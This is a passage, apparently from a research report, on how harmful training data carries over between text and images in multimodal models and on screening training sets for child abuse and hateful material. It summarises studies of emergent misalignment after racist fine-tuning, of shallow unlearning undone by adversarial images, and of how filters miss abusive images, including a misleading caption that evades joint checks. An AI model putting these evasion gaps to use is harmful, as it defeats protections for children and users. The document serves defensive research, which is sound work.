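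Unlearning transferred less well in the reverse direction, from images to text. The team unlearned from image-based requests and then asked 72 text-only questions about the same dangerous subjects. LlamaGuard flagged ten answers from LLaVA as harmful, seven from IDEFICS and two from InstructBLIP. A cruder measure counts every answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a successful attack. It gave 40.3% for LLaVA, compared with 13.9% under LlamaGuard, partly because it includes gibberish. InstructBLIP compresses every image into 32 units before passing it to the language model, and Balaji and colleagues think this bottleneck explains its better transfer. That is a reasonable guess, but they tested only three models, which differ in several ways.

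The unlearning was also shallow, since a more varied set of adversarial images recovered some of the suppressed behaviour. The paper reports recovery of as much as 58–69% in one passage and a success rate of 19.2% in another, possibly because the two scoring methods disagree.

Other unlearning studies had found similar gaps, also in models that already linked images and text. In *PULSE* (2025), unlearning cut a model's accuracy on questions with images from 78.0% to 9.6%, but only from 76.8% to 35.2% on text-only questions about the same information. The model may have lost the link between a face and the facts about that person while keeping many of the facts. *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same imbalance for several standard methods. *CLEAR* (2024) found that an unlearning method's ranking in one modality poorly predicted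 its ranking on tests that combined both.

The modality in which a model first learned something also matters. Wen and colleagues took the model that had learned names from photographs and trained it on descriptions with the wrong names. It largely lost the ability to name people from descriptions but still recognised most of the photographs. A developer who discovers after training that the data included private photographs would be unwise to rely on further training with text to remove what the model learned from them.

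### Harmful fine-tuning

The benefits of safety training can carry over from one modality to another. To study harmful effects, Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 photographs of faces, each with a question and a racist answer. They then asked questions about unrelated subjects, and another model scored the replies from 0 to 100 for misalignment, meaning harmful or bigoted content. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.4 on questions with images.

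The result depended on how many weights the fine-tuning could adjust. At the lowest setting, the tuned model scored 39.1 on questions with images and 1.2 on text-only questions, so the damage was almost entirely limited to questions with images. At a setting sixteen times higher, the scores were 70.7 and 41.2, which shows that harmful behaviour learned from image-and-text examples had spread to text-only conversations.

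This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. Every racist answer in the training set was text, so fine-tuning directly trained the model to write racist text, and the training examples were paired. The two tests also used different questions. The image test used everyday COCO photographs, many of which show people, and a model fine-tuned to insult faces has more opportunity to produce insults there than when answering a general-knowledge question. The scores are high partly because Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three replies to each question, although they found the same trends when they averaged the three.

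Researchers call this spread, from narrow bad training to broad bad behaviour, emergent misalignment. Later work suggests it is less dependable than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. The effect was concentrated in families with more than 200 billion weights, and stopping the training earlier avoided it in most cases. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Gemma 3 4B has about 4 billion weights, so the first paper's findings suggest it should have been unlikely to show the effect. Perhaps openly racist answers cause the effect more readily than the subtler material in other experiments, or perhaps 1,500 of them is a lot for a small model.

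Fine-tuning also presents its harmful examples all together at the end of training. In an unpaired collection, they would be scattered among millions of other items, and the model would keep training on clean data after each one.

### What a language model brings to images

The text used to train a language model can affect how it later handles images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes more than 100 controlled experiments that varied this text and then connected the models to images. Training on code, mathematics and academic writing improved later reasoning about pictures, and the benefit grew steadily as the share of such text increased. Because the original training used only text, these experiments are closer to the unpaired case than most of the evidence in this section. However, researchers could measure the effect only after a further stage had aligned the models with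 images, and the experiments showed the transfer of a useful skill rather than harmful content.

Training on computer code helped with images, even though code isn't about pictures. In the Unpaired Multimodal Learner, by contrast, off-topic text did little, which suggested that a screener could concentrate on text about the same subjects as the images. But when the shared part of a system is an entire language model, text on almost any subject might affect how it handles images.

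Social bias could plausibly spread by this route. A language model trained on many sentences about female nurses might apply that association when it interprets a photograph. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) shows a related failure in a word-completion task, where the language model's predictions could override what the vision-language model had extracted from the image. The task tested ordinary word associations rather than stereotypes.

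Studies of gender bias mostly point to the part of the model that processes images. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traced internal associations such as "florist" with women and "firefighter" with men. These associations were present before safety training and differed from those that the same occupations produced as text alone. The paper concludes that they originate in the vision encoder. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) studied GLIP, an older model that finds objects in photographs, and found that its image component contributed over twice as much gender bias as its text component.

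Neither result rules out text as a source of bias. GLIP's text component still contributed some bias. Many vision encoders, including CLIP's, learned from captioned images, so a stereotype in the encoder may have come from the captions. Separating the effects of images and captions would require an encoder like DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

Some evidence suggests that training on text can reduce an image model's biases. *Debiasing Vison-Language Models with Text-Only Training* (2024) reduced CLIP's reliance on biased cues by tuning it on balanced sentences from a language model, with no images. CLIP is an especially favourable case because its training on paired images and text lets a correction to a sentence also apply to the matching photograph.

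### The case against strong transfer

A model can learn something thoroughly in one modality and be unable to use it in another. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. The model drew the second Harry Potter poster almost perfectly, but its description included Dumbledore's face in the background, where it does not appear.

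The team ran a more controlled version of the experiment on Janus-Pro and Harmon, two open models that generate both images and text. They taught each model to draw 600 invented people from their names, changing only the central language model, which handles both modalities. The models drew the right hair, eyes and accessories most of the time, but when asked in words what colour someone's hair was, they did little better than chance. This happened even though conditions favoured transfer, since the models had trained on paired images and text and the new knowledge was stored in shared weights.

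Wen and colleagues found much better transfer from images to text than *Modal Aphasia* did, but their task was easier. Their model read a description and had to produce a name, as it had in training. The models in *Modal Aphasia* had to produce a description from a name, but had only produced pictures in training. Whether harmful knowledge transfers from images to text may therefore depend on how the model is prompted.

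Poor transfer suggests that abusive images might have little effect on the text a model writes, but it also means that checking that text would miss what the model learned from the images. Aerni and colleagues demonstrated this using pictures of feet as a stand-in for forbidden material. After refusal training in text, Janus-Pro refused 89% of plain requests for feet but only 24% of requests that used an obscure phrase it had learned for them, and its ability to draw feet was intact.

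Safety features also seem to be organised differently for text and images. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten vision-language models for individual neurons that cause refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model using harmful text, but only zero to nine using harmful images with a neutral question. Switching off the neurons found with images had no consistent effect on new images.

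Yet switching off the text neurons lowered refusals for both kinds of data, by 43 percentage points on average for harmful requests in text and by 20 points for harmful images with a neutral question. Refusal learned mainly from text evidently also helped the models refuse harmful images. The search could also have missed visual safety features spread over many neurons, and a later test in the same paper suggests that they are spread out in this way. All ten models had learned to connect images with text, including four built to handle both from the start.

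*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) helps reconcile these results. Researchers recorded the internal signal that harmful text produced in two multimodal models, then added that signal while the models processed risky image-and-text requests they had failed to refuse. This substantially increased the models' tendency to refuse. The models could use the signal with both text and image-and-text requests, but the images had not triggered it on their own.

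The best evidence that a model can learn a concept of harm common to different kinds of data comes from *OmniGuard* (2025), which trained a harm detector on three of four modalities (text, images, audio and video) and tested it on the fourth. The detector scored 79.4 on the modality it had not trained on and 81.8 on those it had, using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. The gap is small, and this is one of very few results that include audio. But the detector was trained to detect harm, and it is hard to say how far a model would learn the same general concept incidentally from harmful items scattered through one collection.

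Gupta and colleagues found image-and-text neurons that formed without paired examples, but these neurons matched less closely on sarcastic lines, where the speaker's face and words disagree. Much hateful material has a similar mismatch, with a cheerful picture beside a vicious caption or the reverse. If the pattern holds for this material, the picture and the caption might each pass on less of the hateful meaning than an openly hateful sentence would, though nobody has tested this.

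Clean data in one modality might also counteract bad data in another. If training on harmful text raises a shared weight and training on clean images lowers it, the two effects partly cancel. Researchers have documented such gradient conflicts in paired training, and Gupta and colleagues do not claim that their method avoids them. But clean images help only on the subjects they cover, like the reliable text in the mushroom example. A conflict may also leave the model worse at both tasks instead of safer.

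Diluting harmful data with harmless data might still limit the damage, but there is little evidence on this. Gulati and Raval reported a misalignment score of 39.12 ± 1.51 when 10% of the examples were harmful. They reported the same score and margin for another experiment, which used fully harmful data and the lowest fine-tuning setting. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 10% figure may be a mistake. Even if it is correct, 10% is at least twice the toxic share that Mendu and colleagues found in web text, and the test involved fine-tuning on paired examples.

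## What a pair lets a filter check, and what is lost without it

Nobody knows how far harmful text would affect an image model, so the cautious choice is to remove it before training. Pairs make filtering easier because a caption can reveal what an image detector misses. For example, a face detector would find nothing in a web page's photograph of a boy on a beach, taken from behind, but the caption "my son's first swim" indicates that the photograph shows a child. In an unpaired collection, the photograph has no caption for a filter to check.

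A pair allows three checks. A filter can examine the image and caption separately and remove the pair if it flags either one, which would work for the boy on the beach. It can judge them together, in case the combination has a meaning that neither has alone. It can also test whether the caption matches the image, which helps find mislabelled items. All the measurements below come from paired images and text, so they show what a developer loses by working without pairs, but they don't cover audio.

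### Removing a pair if either half looks bad

*DataComp* (2023) describes an early filter of this kind, used on a pool of image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A toxic-comment classifier scored each caption from 0 to 1 in categories such as threats and sexually explicit language, and the filter used a strict cut-off of 0.1. A second classifier, built on CLIP's embeddings, checked the images. It classified 97.4% of its test images correctly, but the same error rate across the pool's 12.8 billion pairs would mean over 300 million mistakes.

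The 2024 audit *Who's in and who's out?* estimated that about 130 million pairs in the filtered pool came from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as unsuitable for work. The estimate counts whole sites, so it may include harmless images such as logos and payment buttons. But the audit also found sexually explicit captions that the text filter should have caught.

A smaller, more recent clean-up shows what the image and the caption each contribute to filtering. Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, screened the 558,000 captioned images in LLaVA's pretraining set. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier for images, flagged 7,600 images, and a language model that read its explanations confirmed 7,111 of those flags. A text classifier flagged 892 captions. The team removed every pair with a confirmed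 image flag or a flagged caption, which came to 7,531 pairs, or 1.35% of the set.

By subtraction, both the image and the caption were flagged in 472 pairs, and the caption check added only 420 pairs that the image check had passed, less than 6% of all flagged pairs. A flagged caption was about 40 times as likely to be paired with a flagged image as it would have been by chance. Nobody checked the flags by hand, so some of those 420 pairs may be harmless, and the number of toxic pairs that both classifiers missed is unknown.

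Hateful captions often accompany ordinary pictures. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran a hate-speech detector on 12.8 million captions from LAION-2B-en, a set of English image-text pairs from the web. LAION, the group that published the set, had scored each pair for unsuitable content from the image alone. The detector marked 6.25% of captions as hateful where LAION's score was above the recommended cut-off, and 0.24% where it was below. But most images scored below the cut-off, so given the overall rate of 0.344%, roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions must have accompanied images that passed. Some captions described sexual violence against women even though the pictures were inoffensive.

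Losing the pair matters little in cases like these. A developer with separate collections would screen the text anyway, and the caption is just as hateful without its picture. The developer could even keep the inoffensive image, which the either-half rule discards. The loss matters more for items like the photograph of the boy, which a detector would flag only if it also had the other half.

### How much captions help to find images of children

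Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of that loss in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. They compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children, then trained image generators on filtered data. Most such pictures are innocent, but child-safety organisations recommend removing them from training sets that also contain adult sexual content.

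Creţu and colleagues used two hand-labelled test sets. The first, CC3M-10k, comes from *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025). It contains 10,000 images in which software had detected people, taken from a Google collection of web images with tidied-up captions. Of these, 1,675 showed someone who looked under 18 and 8,262 did not, and the tests left out the 63 on which the labellers disagreed. Drawings, statues and partly visible bodies all counted. For the second set, LAION-Face-2k, Creţu and colleagues labelled 2,000 pairs from a collection of faces with much rawer captions, and found 237 images of children.

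The caption methods were word lists, the longest of which had 556 terms, and the large language model DeepSeek-V3. The image methods included programs that estimate age from faces or bodies, and LLaVA-7B, which was asked whether the picture contained a child. Most combined methods flagged a pair if either an image detector or a caption detector did. The table gives the method with the highest recall in each group, from the paper's main results.

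| Test set and evidence | Best method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M-10k, caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M-10k, image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M-10k, both | LLaVA-7B and word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| LAION-Face-2k, caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| LAION-Face-2k, image | Amazon Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
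| LAION-Face-2k, both | Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

On CC3M-10k, captions cut the share of children's pictures that were missed from 12.1% to 6.1%, or from about 200 pictures to about 100. On LAION-Face-2k, the share fell from 13.9% to 7.6%, a difference of only about 15 pictures. A developer without captions would therefore miss nearly twice as many children's pictures.

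The higher detection rate of the combined methods overstates the value of captions, because these methods also flag far more pictures without children. On CC3M-10k, the false positive rate rose from 10.9% to 35.0%. Almost any detector will find more targets if it is allowed that many false positives, so the methods are not being compared at equal strictness.

The full results include some fairer comparisons. On CC3M-10k, LLaVA-7B found 87.9% of the children from the image alone, with a false positive rate of 10.9%. When Creţu and colleagues told it that it must also use the caption, it found 87.5%, with a false positive rate of 10.5%, so the caption added nothing. On LAION-Face-2k, letting the same model read the caption raised recall from 80.2% to 85.7% and the false positive rate from 3.0% to 3.9%. That looks like a real gain, but it amounts to 13 pictures.

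The word list behind the 93.9% figure is imprecise because it matches parts of words, so "brat" flags any caption containing "celebration". Without the list, LLaVA-7B had 89.8% recall on CC3M-10k when given both image and caption. Adding the list caught 40% of the pictures of children that LLaVA had missed, but it also flagged 25% of the pictures without children that LLaVA had correctly passed. On LAION-Face-2k, the list caught 11% of the missed pictures and flagged 15% of the correctly passed ones, which is about as well as flagging at random would have done.

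Creţu and colleagues nevertheless used this combination to filter all 34.3 million images in LAION-Face, because their most effective method would have cost an estimated $23,400 and taken 11,920 days processing one image at a time. They estimate that about 519,000 pictures of children remained after filtering.

Captions help a weak image detector much more. In the earlier test by Kireev and colleagues, Amazon Rekognition detected 64.1% of the children on CC3M-10k, with a false positive rate of 5.1%. Raising its age cut-off until it detected 74.9% would have multiplied the false positive rate by 5.5, to about 28%. Adding DeepSeek's classification of the captions instead raised recall to 75.3%, with a false positive rate of 8.2%. Rekognition relies on faces and found none in 15.5% of the pictures of children. No age cut-off could have caught those, but a caption might mention the child.

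Adding DeepSeek to LLaVA-7B, by contrast, raised recall on CC3M-10k by only about two points. A variant of LLaVA with a different language model reached 90.0% recall from images alone, with fewer false positives than the version in the table. These models are small and old. Newer ones are probably better at spotting children in pictures, and if so, captions will add even less.

### Captions and images tend to miss the same children

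If the two detectors made independent errors, a pair would escape only when both happened to fail. With image recall $r_i$ and caption recall $r_c$, the either-half rule would then have a recall of

$$r_{\text{both}} = 1-(1-r_i)(1-r_c)$$

For Amazon Rekognition and DeepSeek on LAION-Face-2k, this gives $1 - 0.139 \times 0.325$, or 95.5%, but the actual figure was 92.4%. The next table repeats the calculation for the other combinations, using their detectors' recall.

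| Combination | Image recall | Caption recall | Predicted if independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kireev and colleagues, CC3M-10k | 64.1% | 45.9% | 80.6% | 75.3% |
| Creţu and colleagues, CC3M-10k | 89.8% | 57.0% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Creţu and colleagues, LAION-Face-2k | 86.1% | 67.5% | 95.5% | 92.4% |

All three fall short. In the middle row, the image detector also read the caption, so the two results were not fully independent. The first row is a cleaner comparison, and Kireev and colleagues give a breakdown for it. DeepSeek, which read the captions, and Rekognition, which read the images, both caught 34.7% of the children's pictures. DeepSeek alone caught 11.2%, Rekognition alone caught 29.4%, and neither caught 24.7%. DeepSeek therefore caught 54% of the pictures that Rekognition caught, but only 31% of those it missed, where the captions were most needed.

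Some of these misses happen because a child in the far background is hard for software to detect and seems not worth mentioning to whoever writes the caption. For example, one of the missed captions describes a humpback whale washed up on a beach but doesn't mention the child in the picture.

A second image detector can partly replace the caption. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, uses two public classifiers and an internal one, and drops an image if any of them flags it. This removed another 1.19 million images after an earlier safety revision, and it would work just as well on images without captions. But detectors that use the same pixels may miss the same images, and *MONET* does not report their combined recall.

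The benchmark results also may not apply to other captions and other targets. Kireev and colleagues expected caption methods to do worse on raw web captions than on the tidy ones in CC3M-10k, but DeepSeek did better on the rawer set. Perhaps this is because Google had replaced names in the CC3M captions with general terms such as "actor", which would hide a famous child, or because the rawer set is a collection of faces, where children are more often the main subject. Captions may be less reliable for harmful images, since people who post abusive pictures have a reason to describe them as something else, unlike parents who post a photograph of their daughter.

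### Harm that exists only in the combination

The either-half rule misses every pair whose halves are harmless alone but harmful together. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. A filter would pass either half alone, but together they are an insult. The same sentence over a picture of roses would not be. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) describes a more offensive case, in which the word "blast" suggests an explosion when it appears beside a man in traditional dress, but a good time when it appears beside friends at a party.

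Kiela and colleagues built a set of 10,000 memes around this problem. Where possible, they made harmless versions of each hateful meme by changing only the picture or only the words, so that a detector could not succeed by learning suspicious words alone. Half of the test memes were hateful, and four-fifths of those were hateful only when the picture and words were combined. A detector that perfectly recognised hateful pictures and hateful sentences, but never considered them together, would classify 60% of the test memes correctly.

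The models of the time did little better than that. The image-only models scored about 53% and the text-only model scored 62.8%. Averaging the scores of an image model and a text model, which resembles checking the halves separately, gave 63.2%. The best model that processed both together reached 69.5%, and people reached 84.7%. These scores are more than six years old and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The ordering is still informative, because adding a separate image score barely improved on the text-only result.

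The test doesn't measure how common such material is, because Kiela and colleagues chose the mix of memes to make the task difficult. They also removed memes with slurs, which could be identified from the text alone.

Unpaired training removes many of these combinations without any filter. If the skunk is in one collection and the compliment is in another, with nothing to connect them, the model has no insult to learn. But a meme is usually a single image file with the words printed on it, so it keeps its whole meaning in an unpaired image collection. A screener can still judge the words and picture together by extracting the text from the image, but a detector that analyzes only the scene behind the words would miss that meaning.

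Judging both halves of a pair together can also show that an item is harmless. A caption can show that a clinical picture in a medical collection was taken for a medical purpose, as the Houston father's messages to the pediatrician did for his photographs.

A harder problem, which Creţu and colleagues point out, is that a generator trained on both pictures of children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no CSAM. A collection could therefore be dangerous even if every item passed every check, joint or separate, which is why the recommendation is to remove one of the two kinds of material. The same reasoning applies when the two are in different collections, once a model has a shared representation, though Creţu and colleagues studied only generators trained on captioned images.

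Pairs don't solve this problem, since each pair may be acceptable on its own. The screener has to consider what the collections contain together, so whoever screens the images needs to know what is in the text. In a large project, different teams may well screen the images and the text.

### Testing whether the halves agree

LAION relied heavily on the remaining check. For *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021), it collected images from Common Crawl together with their alt-text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see the picture. CLIP turned each image into an embedding $u$ and each description into an embedding $v$. The filter then computed their cosine similarity:

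$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION dropped every pair below 0.3, a cut-off it chose by looking at examples. For *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), it lowered the cut-off to 0.28 for English and 0.26 for other languages, which still removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs.

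The test is good at finding unsuitable data, such as a photograph of a teapot described as "IMG_4402" or "best prices online", but it was not designed to detect harm. An accurate description of a pornographic picture matches the picture very well, and a racist caption may also match its picture if CLIP has learned the same association. In the DataComp audit, about 33 million of the 130 million pairs from unsuitable sites passed an agreement filter.

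Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, had already found the same weakness in LAION-400M. Searching it for ordinary words such as "Asian" or "aunty" returned pornography. They also looked at 34,516 pairs whose text contained "desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. In 11,782 of them, the text or the web address included a term such as "porn" or "sex". LAION's own tag, which CLIP had assigned from the image, marked only 164 of these as unsuitable and 9,327 as unlikely to be. The search terms included ambiguous words such as "hot" and "adult", so many of the 9,327 may have been harmless, though it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

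LAION used CLIP to measure how well images matched their text, to filter out illegal content and to detect pornography, so a picture that CLIP misread could get past all three checks. For LAION-5B, it tagged offensive material and let users decide whether to exclude it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts that LAION later released a cleaned version after the discovery of links to suspected CSAM.

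The agreement test cannot be applied to unlabelled, unpaired data, because no particular text is meant to match a given image. A screener could compare a photograph of a teapot with every sentence in the text collection, but most of the sentences would not be about teapots, and that mismatch would not indicate a fault. If the images have class labels, part of the test is still possible. CLIP can compare a photograph with the label "guinea pig" much as it would with a caption, and a low score is a reason to look again. CLIP would probably be less help with a lookalike, such as a viceroy butterfly labelled "monarch".

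### Captions that reassure falsely

These checks depend on a caption that describes the picture, which images on the open web often lack. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe cite research that found alt-text on only about half of the images on even reputable, busy websites, and on 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets. Some site owners fill the alt-text field with search terms to improve their ranking. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, still warns that raw web pairs are often mismatched, boilerplate or spam. A developer who moves from such pairs to unpaired images therefore loses less ability to check the data than if every caption had described its image.

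How much damage a misleading caption does depends on the check. Under the either-half rule, an innocent caption can't clear an image that the image detector has flagged, but the screener may count the clean caption as a second safeguard and set the image detector too leniently. When a model judges both halves together, the caption can change the model's judgment of the image. LLaVA-7B found 89.8% of the children on CC3M-10k when told that it could use the caption, but 87.5% when told that it must. False positives fell as well, so the model may just have become less ready to report a child, but captions that fail to mention a child would have the same effect.

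Someone can try to get an abusive picture past a filter that checks images and captions together by giving it a dull caption about a family holiday. This doesn't work in an unpaired collection, because the filter checks the picture without its caption.

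## Screening image collections

A filter for an unpaired image collection can use only the pixels of each image and, if the developer kept it, the web address it came from. The usual checks, in order of increasing effort, are lists of bad addresses, fingerprints of known files, trained classifiers, vision-language models and human reviewers, all of which work without captions. But most published results come from captioned collections or from pictures that people uploaded to online services, so error rates on a raw scrape of images may be quite different.

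### Web addresses

A screener can compare each image's address with a list of pages or sites known to host abuse, and skip the matches. The check takes almost no computing power and happens before the download, which keeps the listed files off the developer's machines. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM online and works to get it taken down.

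Lists of reported web addresses go out of date as hosts remove the pages and the same pictures turn up elsewhere. In 2024, LAION checked the five billion links in LAION-5B against material from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). It reported that the IWF's list of addresses matched one link and its fingerprints of image files matched 17 (LAION, 2024).

Blocking whole sites would catch more, but the known CSAM in LAION-5B came from many kinds of site. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* mentions mainstream social media and popular adult video sites among the sources. Most developers could do without the adult sites, but blocking the social networks would also remove many ordinary photographs.

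### Fingerprints of known images

One of the two forms of hash matching uses an exact hash, such as MD5, which turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files give identical strings, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. A computer can quickly look up a string in a list of millions, and nobody has to open the picture. But the lookup misses every copy that somebody has resized, cropped or saved again at lower quality.

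A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks. Suppose a screener divides a photograph of a lighthouse into four squares with average brightness 210, 170, 90 and 50. The median is 130, so writing 1 for each brighter square and 0 for each darker one gives the hash 1100. Halving the photograph's width changes the whole file, but the averages might become 209, 171, 90 and 51, which still give 1100.

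Real systems use more detail. PDQ, which Meta published for anyone to use, shrinks the image to a small grey square, measures 256 broad patterns of light and dark in it, and records whether each is stronger than the median. The result is a string of 256 ones and zeros. The distance between two fingerprints $h$ and $h'$ is the number of places where they differ:

$$d(h,h') = \sum_{k=1}^{256} \lvert h_k - h'_k \rvert$$

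Meta suggests counting a distance of 31 or less as a match. Two strings of random bits would differ in 128 places on average, with a standard deviation of 8, so a distance of 31 would be about 12 standard deviations below the average. Real fingerprints are less random, and nearly blank pictures can match by accident. A heavy crop or a rotation moves the patterns around and can prevent a copy from matching its original. Raising the limit catches some of these altered copies but also produces more false matches.

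Matching also needs a list of known material. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, notes that not every service supplies both the software and the list. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of CSAM in the United States, offers lists that include AI-generated material.

No list can contain a picture that nobody has reported yet. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, makes this point about newly created material in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Blackmail of children and generative AI are both adding to this material. A second photograph of the same abuse, taken from across the room, will usually have a different fingerprint from the first, so a list containing only the first will miss it.

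Checking images takes little computing power, but access to the tools can be slow. PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hash, is available as an online service that fetches an image from its address and checks it. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), David Thiel, who led the Stanford investigation of LAION-5B, said he thought the service's default limit was five queries a second. At that rate, checking all of LAION-5B would take about 37 years. A developer licensed to run the software on its own machines can check images much faster.

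### Classifiers for new material

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can catch material that is not on any list. It scores how likely each image is to show abuse, and the developer chooses the score above which to flag an image. Classifiers also flag innocent pictures, which hash matching rarely does. Google and Thorn, an American child-safety organisation, offer these classifiers.

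Until recently, outsiders knew very little about how well these tools work. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its new CSAM image classifier. ROOST calls it the first model card for a tool of this kind. A model card describes what a model is for, how its developer tested it and where it performs poorly.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. For every 100 images the existing tool flagged, the new one would flag 52, so its precision would be about $1/0.52$, or 1.92 times as high. This agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would have roughly half as many images to check, but about as many abusive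 images would be missed as before.

OpenAI's 48% estimate comes from images that users uploaded, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a training collection. People upload abusive images to a chatbot on purpose, while a web scrape picks them up by accident, and they are extremely rare there. LAION removed 2,236 links to suspected abusive images from LAION-5B, or about one in 2.6 million. A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a false positive rate of only 0.1% would find about 2,000 of them, but it would also flag nearly six million innocent images.

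Three companies that tested the classifier early got results that are hard to compare. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on the company's decisions as well as the classifier's accuracy. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The first two figures concern precision, the third concerns recall, and all three depend on what each company's users upload.

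*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights a worrying racial gap in the recall of the main detection signal, which was about 61.3% for abusive images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. The classifier therefore missed about 38.7% of the abusive images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the share it missed for the other groups. If a developer filtered a training collection with it and the same gap appeared there, images of abused Black children would be over-represented among the abusive images that remained.

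The card doesn't establish why this happens. Rodriguez and colleagues note that OpenAI depends on datasets from third parties and that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look. They also suspect that other classifiers have similar gaps, which seems likely, though no other developer has published the figures. The classifier is also weaker on the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video. A developer that knows about these weaknesses can lower the cut-off for the affected images or send more of them to reviewers, but with an undocumented classifier it would not know which images to choose.

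### Policy questions and human judgment

A developer can screen images by giving a vision-language model a written policy and asking whether each image breaks it. The model returns an answer and, if asked, a reason. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, whereas a classifier needs new labelled examples and more training. For instance, a medical developer could tell the model to allow clinical photographs of skin conditions but reject any image that shows a patient's face.

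Vision-language models are more flexible but take more computing time. Creţu and colleagues estimate that the most effective method they tested for finding pictures of children would cost less than a tenth of a cent per image, but about $3.8 million for a collection of 5.5 billion. It makes sense to run a vision-language model after the cheaper checks, on images that those checks can't classify confidently. However, any images that the checks wrongly pass will never reach the model.

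Developers cannot assume that a general moderation tool covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM). OpenAI's moderation service accepts text and images, but OpenAI says that its category for sexual content involving minors works only on text, and that the service does not replace a dedicated CSAM detector. Runway combines hash matching, child-safety classifiers and moderation by language models to screen its training data.

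Human reviewers handle the cases that software can't settle. They can recognise a false match or a medical purpose, but they can't always tell whether someone in a picture is 17 or 19. They are also slow, and the work can harm them. Rodriguez and colleagues cite research on the mental health risks to investigators who look at large amounts of traumatic material. This is a good reason to aim for high precision, which lets reviewers open fewer files for each correct decision. Reviewers of CSAM also need a legal right to view it and somewhere to report it.

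### The LAION-5B case

The best-documented search of a training collection examined LAION-5B and used all of these methods except the vision-language model. LAION-5B held more than five billion links to images on the web, with descriptions, and developers had used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so anyone training on the set had to download them.

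In 2023 an outsider told the Stanford Internet Observatory that the LAION dataset seemed to contain abusive material and that nobody had acted on earlier warnings. Thiel's team ran a sample of the images through PhotoDNA and found no matches. From about September they checked images that were more likely to be abusive, selected by their keywords and by LAION's own scores for sexual content, and found matches.

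Thiel's team sent the addresses of the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to look at such material. The Centre removed false matches and noted cases where the person's age was unclear. The team then used the confirmed images to search more widely. LAION-5B came with an embedding for each image, so the team could look for other images whose embeddings were closest to those of the confirmed ones. The Centre's checks came first because a false match among the starting images would have filled the results with irrelevant ones.

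The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to run through PhotoDNA. The team ran images that matched nothing through Thorn's classifier and sent the highest-scoring ones to the Centre. Finally, they compared the exact fingerprints stored with the dataset against a list from NCMEC. This required no downloads but could find only unaltered files.

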